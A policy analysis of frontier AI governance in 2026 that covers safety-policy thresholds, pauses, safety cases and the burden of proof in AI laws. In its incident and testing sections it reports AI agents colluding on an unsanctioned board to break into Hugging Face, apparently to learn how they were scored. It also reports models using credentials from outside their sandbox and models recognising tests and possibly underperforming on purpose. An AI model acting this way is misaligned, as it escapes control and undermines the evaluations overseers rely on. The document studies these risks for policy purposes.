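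Under version 3, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to security research, to keeping and analysing records of all its important AI development work, and to closer checks on its models' goals. It doesn't require a pause. The announcement therefore fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when candour has milder consequences. Other explanations are that METR had published its findings five days earlier and that American law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus. Liability to shareholders may have contributed as much to public knowledge of the risk as the safety policy did.

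### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI paused work on its models twice in 2026, both times after an incident rather than after a model reached a capability threshold. In July its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

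OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company over it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release. Anthropic had given up the requirement to meet a standard of this kind in February. OpenAI's version puts the burden of proof on the people who want to move a model forward,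 but the company still judges the case itself.

An incident is a much clearer trigger than a capability. Once OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, nobody had to estimate the probability that they could. Steamboat explosions and the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide led Congress to act for the same reason. But an incident trigger works only if the first incident is small enough to survive, and Karnofsky had designed tripwires for dangers where it might not be. The threshold policies were supposed to produce a pause before anything went wrong, but both of OpenAI's pauses came after an incident.

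Anthropic slowed down in November, though there had been no incident and no rule required it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. During the delay, it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

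In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. The events of 2026 don't quite contradict him, since the policies didn't cause these delays. But the delays show that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks and survive, which weakens the case against short, binding pauses.

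### Models that recognise tests

Every threshold policy relies on testing models, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which it had deliberately weakened. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

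The improvement may be real, since better training could easily explain a fall of that size. But the numbers would be the same if the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledged that such suspicion makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 5% of real situations, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of 300 tests would then show how it behaves in real situations, and it would pass all 30 with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean tests would show that the failure rate is below 1%, yet this model, with a rate of 5%, would pass all 300 about one time in five. If it could not recognise tests, it would almost never pass all 300.

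A boiler works the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests because the company had installed software that recognised the tests and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust on the road. AI developers can similarly monitor models in ordinary use, as Anthropic does with its internal transcripts. However, this evidence arrives only after people inside the company have started using the model, so it can't inform the decision about whether to allow internal use.

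Test recognition also weakens the evidence about what a model can do, because a model that suspects it is being tested could fail on purpose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Besides tests, its argument relies on experience with earlier models, monitoring, and barriers that should limit the damage if a model has harmful goals.

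This makes the argument more like a nuclear safety case, in which an operator adds barriers because it can't be sure any one will hold. The barriers need testing too, preferably by something other than the model they are meant to contain. The August report has a section where Claude reviews the risk assessment. Anthropic advises developers to consider, once AI systems do much of the research behind such assessments, whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

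## Who must prove what in AI law, 2023 to 2026

At first, frontier AI companies decided for themselves what they had to prove about their models and whether they had proved it. Since 2023, legislators have been trying to take over at least part of that job. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws for frontier developers, but none requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

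### Licences and affirmative safety

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its rules. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to get permits. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, dismissed the comment as predictable from Cato. A prior restraint is an order that stops people from publishing something, and American courts very rarely allow one. The objection applies only if releasing a model counts as speech rather than something more like selling a medicine, for which the government can require approval first.

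A licensing law also has to specify what an applicant must show. *Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and colleagues, proposes that developers of high-risk AI make a positive case that their work keeps risks below limits set by a regulator. The evidence would cover both the model, including how it behaves, what researchers can see of its internal workings and how the company trained it, and the company itself, including its security and emergency plans.

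The broadest licensing plan so far is a framework modeled on bank charters, which Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, released in October 2026. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charters would have to be renewed every ten years and that high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities. Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill, and the framework doesn't define "AI company".

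Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban "superintelligence". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a summary of their plan defines the term to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A permanent ban involves no burden of proof, because nothing a company could show would lift it.

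### The parts of a safety case

Most proposals that put the burden on developers would have them write a safety case, as British nuclear operators do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which all this holds. The reader is supposed to assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

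Suppose a company wants to offer a new chat model on its website and writes a safety case for it. The objective, taken from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths should be below 1 in 10 million a year. The case covers use by customers with accounts on the website, with an automatic monitor watching for misuse. The company must write a new case once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, for instance through extra training. The company argues that the model isn't capable enough to help anyone kill 1,000 people. Its evidence is a list of dangerous abilities drawn up by outside experts, and test results showing that the model doesn't have them.

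In a safety case, the company has to show that it ran the tests, as it would for a checklist, and also explain why passing them means the risk is low enough. A reviewer could reject the case because the experts' list left out a way of killing people, even if every test result was correct.

The objective is hard to meet, even for a single danger such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. If experts think a model with this ability would create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of someone using it to kill 1,000 people, the company has to show that the chance its tests missed the ability is below 1 in 10,000. A typical experiment accepts a 1 in 20 chance of a misleading result, which is 500 times too high.

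With a second barrier, the company has to prove much less with its tests. If it can show that its filters block 99% of dangerous requests, a chance of up to 1 in 100 that the tests missed the ability is acceptable. But this assumes that the filters and the tests fail independently. A mistaken idea about which questions are dangerous could weaken both, much as one flood can disable both of a reactor's diesel generators.

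### Would the rule be a ban?

Buhl and colleagues support safety cases but concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities than those of 2024. This supports the objection that requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. Some people who fear the technology would accept a ban, because they think a company shouldn't build a system unless it can show that the system won't cause a catastrophe.

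But nuclear history suggests that the rule wouldn't have to be a ban. When Congress told reactor owners in 1954 to show adequate protection, nobody could calculate the chance of a meltdown, and the first full estimate came 21 years later. The government licensed reactors anyway because they were far from cities and had strong containment buildings. An AI regulator could similarly accept tests, filters and monitoring as good enough for now. This would probably leave gaps, as it did in the nuclear rules, which covered breaks in the largest pipe but neglected small leaks. The companies would at least have to pay for research into better evidence.

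Some critics in industries that already use safety cases argue that an adequate one is so difficult to write and review that the result is false confidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Accidents are too rare to compare plants that have a safety case with plants that don't.

### Waiting for evidence

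While supporters of licensing worked out what developers should prove, opponents of regulation wanted the burden of proof to fall on its supporters. In 2024 academics, executives and politicians called for "evidence-based" AI policy. According to the newsletter Transformer, many of them doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed a California bill about that danger. Transformer broadly accepted their premise, since nobody had yet seen an AI system help an amateur design a biological weapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. But a law that waits for such evidence can come only after the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

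If companies may release models by default, they can keep releasing them while regulators wait for evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also pointed out that companies hold much of the relevant evidence about AI, so the earliest laws should require them to produce it. The EPA's long difficulty in ordering tests of industrial chemicals supports such a requirement.

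*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) defends acting early on worst-case grounds. Tokson was answering an argument in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. He replied that governments already act on risks they can't quantify, such as pandemics. When the probabilities are unclear and a catastrophe is a serious possibility, he would choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. This is the maximin rule, which Gardiner used to interpret the precautionary principle.

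He also thinks people can roughly estimate the probability of extinction by multiplying the chances of each step. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone builds a superintelligent AI, a 40% chance that it then has harmful goals, and a 40% chance that it then wipes out humanity. The combined chance is 6.4%. But if each figure could be half or double the estimate, the result could be anywhere from 0.8% to 51%. A government willing to accept a 1% risk would allow the technology at the lower end and forbid it at the upper end. The estimate is useful because it suggests that the risk is probably not negligible, but the decision would still depend on who had the burden of proof.

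Tokson relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts gave at least a 10% probability to extinction or something equivalent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least that probability, depending on how the question was worded.

The maximin argument is much stronger for modest requirements than for a halt to development. Requiring a company to test its models and publish a safety plan creates no new catastrophe, so it comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. Opponents of a halt fear that it would lead to a catastrophe too. In his November 2026 essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Dario Amodei rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". To apply maximin, a government must then decide which catastrophe is worse, and people who disagree about AI usually disagree about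 that as well.

In 2024, a group of prominent researchers proposed that governments decide in advance which evidence would trigger which policy. They called for "a forward-looking design, or blueprint" (quoted in Transformer) that would match particular capabilities or harms to candidate responses. Such a blueprint would be an if-then commitment written by a government instead of a company. Its main advantage is that sceptics who ask for evidence would have to say what evidence would change their minds.

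Transformer's writer favoured requiring companies to write and keep such commitments but letting them choose the content, because nobody knew enough to fix particular triggers in law. If legislators waited until a model crossed a tripwire before starting work, passing a law could take another 24 months. This delay has since happened to some extent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and five months later Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI.

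### SB 1047: from assurance to care

The evidence campaign opposed California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. It addressed "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon.

Earlier versions of California's SB 1047 required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to certify its compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. American nuclear reactors must meet a standard with the same name. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing the law before any harm occurred. In August legislators dropped the new agency and the perjury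 clause, and changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". They also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties largely to cases where a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

Suppose a company runs every known test for biological danger on its model, and the results are unclear. It can't honestly give reasonable assurance about the model, so under the earlier wording it would have had to hold the model back. But it has probably taken reasonable care, because it did everything a careful developer could, so under the later wording it could release the model after adding appropriate safeguards.

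Changing one word therefore changed what the company had to prove, from a fact about the model to a fact about its own conduct. It also nearly reversed the burden of proof, because care is the usual test in negligence cases, where the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take care. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the company would win.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, but he also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

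### Laws that enforce companies' own promises

A year later, Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework on how it handles catastrophic risk, and must follow it. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

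Under SB 53, California has to prove only that a company broke its own published rules, which is much easier than proving that a model is dangerous. But the company writes those rules, and it can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, which would have been lawful if the company met this condition. Like the EU's chemicals law, SB 53 makes companies produce information but leaves the burden of persuasion with the authorities.

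New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

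Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit gives the state a second source of facts about a company, but it doesn't stop the company from releasing a model.

The EU requires developers to justify more. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can rebut this only with a well-supported argument that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the developer must assess and reduce the risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and to send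 the European Commission a report defending that conclusion.

The developer chooses the criteria for "acceptable", within limits set by the code, and doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. But the Commission can demand information, test the model itself, restrict it or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

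### The American bills of 2026

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI in early December 2026, but in June of that year the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The research group LawAI called this "a de facto licensing regime". The controls lasted nearly three weeks, and the government didn't have to prove anything to a judge before imposing them.

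Since September the official approach has been voluntary. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump calls it "morally binding". Senator Adam Schiff replied that there was "too much profit motive" for moral authority to be enough, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

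*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills that would replace the accord with law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and submit to assessment by government-licensed organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The original bill would have replaced state laws on audits, incident reports and disclosure. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would set only a federal minimum. She had not published the new text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries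 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, the date on his news release. It is the only one of the three that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a rule like this, a developer whose evidence is unclear has to wait. Much will depend on whether developers can go ahead if the regulator misses a deadline, as drug companies could under the 1938 law, or must keep waiting, as nuclear applicants do.

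The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argued that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

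The SAFE AI Act draft would also let the regulator require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Under the other bills, the government looks at one model at a time, so a company could keep all its models within the limits while moving too fast for anyone to check the next one. Hashim and colleagues rate the draft the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

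A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not apply to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

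Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body for the AI industry. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House was considering a similar body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation that American stockbrokers must join and fund, and it writes and enforces rules under a federal agency's supervision. An AI body of this kind could hire experts quickly and update its tests without waiting for Congress. However, the companies funding it would have an interest in easy tests. Its effect on the burden of proof would depend on whether a company could release a model that had failed its tests.

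The table compares the main laws and proposals, including a draft bill from Anthropic.

| Law or proposal | Status, early December 2026 | Who must show what | Standard | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | The state, that the developer broke its duties | Reasonable care | Release allowed |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | The state, that the developer broke disclosure rules or its own framework | Ordinary civil proof | Release allowed |
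| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Much as in California | Ordinary civil proof | Release allowed |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | Much as in California, with evidence from yearly audits | Ordinary civil proof | Release allowed |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, code voluntary | The developer, that risks are acceptable | The developer's own criteria, within limits | Release allowed, but the Commission can restrict it |
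| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, revision outlined | The commerce secretary, that there is danger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Release allowed |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | The developer, that the model merits approval | The regulator's conditions | Release forbidden |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer, that the model meets standards | Government safety standards | No use before testing |
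| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | The Commerce Department, to a judge | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe | Release allowed |
| Industry standards body | Idea only | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The prospects for any of these improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats are still short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto by Trump, who has resisted regulating the industry.

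### Taking the evidence to a judge

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, puts the heaviest burden on the government. The government could block a model only if a disaster, defined as losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, were foreseeable and imminent. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

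*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that under the bill, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He added that the department would have to show why no alternative to blocking the model would prevent the catastrophe. The EPA lost the 1991 asbestos case partly because it had not worked through every milder option.

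Suppose blocking a model for three months would cost $2 billion, and the department believes the model has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of harm in that time. The expected harm is $5 billion, so blocking it is worthwhile. But a judge who had to be convinced that the catastrophe was imminent might well refuse, because there is a 90% chance it wouldn't happen.

The evaluators' findings could also be weak evidence. Evaluators would register with the department but wouldn't need a licence, and the developers would choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Steamboat inspectors competed for owners' fees in the same way before 1852.

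Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to criticism that the burden of proof in the company's draft bill was too high. Mowshowitz reprints his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino thought the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, and he compared the process to existing emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also promised to revise the parts that override state laws, and noted that a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release.

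Mowshowitz pointed out that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer has been notified. He also thought the comparison failed because ordinary workplace dangers don't include the permanent loss of human control over the future. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it in court later. Anthropic has reason to fear that power after what the Commerce Department did to it in June. Bullock considered the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still limit these powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

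A law could protect companies from abuse without making the government prove everything in advance. It could let the commerce secretary suspend a model for two weeks on a reasonable suspicion, but require convincing evidence for a longer suspension. This would limit the harm from a mistake when the evidence was weakest.

Amodei has since gone further than his company's draft. On 30 November he outlined legislation that would require testing, give evaluators employee-like access, and let the government enforce an if-then commitment by blocking the training or use of any model whose capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

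### Making developers pay for near misses

In all these schemes, officials look at a model before it causes serious harm. Liability has the advantage that a court doesn't need to predict anything, because someone has already suffered a loss. But as Shavell showed, the prospect of paying damages deters a company too little when the harm could exceed what it owns. The worst AI catastrophes would be an extreme case, since they might leave no courts to award damages and nobody to collect them.

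In 2024, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed using punitive damages to cover uninsurable risks, which he defines as risks of harm so large that no court could make the company pay for it. Courts would add these damages in smaller cases that could have turned into such a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk before the catastrophe happens.

Suppose that each year a company's way of testing models has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 1 in 20 chance of causing a break-in that costs the victim $10 million. With ordinary damages, the company expects to pay $500,000 a year, so it has almost no reason to change its testing. To make it face the full $1 billion, a court would have to add $20 billion to the damages for a break-in ($1 billion divided by 1/20).

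That is 2,000 times the victim's loss, and in 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards above nine times the loss would satisfy the Constitution. Courts can consider harm that might have happened, which helps Weil's argument, but a judge would still have to accept the figure of 1 in 10,000. A licensing agency would need the same kind of estimate, though a court could at least base its estimate on the details of an actual incident. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a practice Weil would have to change.

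Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), he and Mackenzie Arnold stress that insurance complements clear tort liability but can't replace it. An insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to check what its customer is doing.

Legislators have shown some interest in keeping or extending liability. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If developers were liable however careful they had been, a victim would have to prove only what the model did. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei's outline would add safety rules to existing liability law, and companies would remain liable even if they had followed the rules. Rules written in advance can otherwise give a company an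 excuse when it follows them and still causes harm.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

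The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, which would violate California's law on unfair business practices. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. To win on nuisance, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. A regulator deciding whether to permit the testing would have to weigh much the same things.

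The fines may be small, since California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. It could count far more if it treated every misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and is seeking court orders that would change how the company works.

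OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Common practice isn't always a good defence in American law. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

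No court has ruled on the allegations, and the state bears the burden of proving them. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. Mowshowitz reports that eight states have asked for an order barring the company from further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, and from creating models that can improve themselves "until they can ensure that such models will be aligned with human values". If a judge granted the order, OpenAI would have to show that its models were safe before continuing this work, although no legislature had passed a law requiring it to do so.
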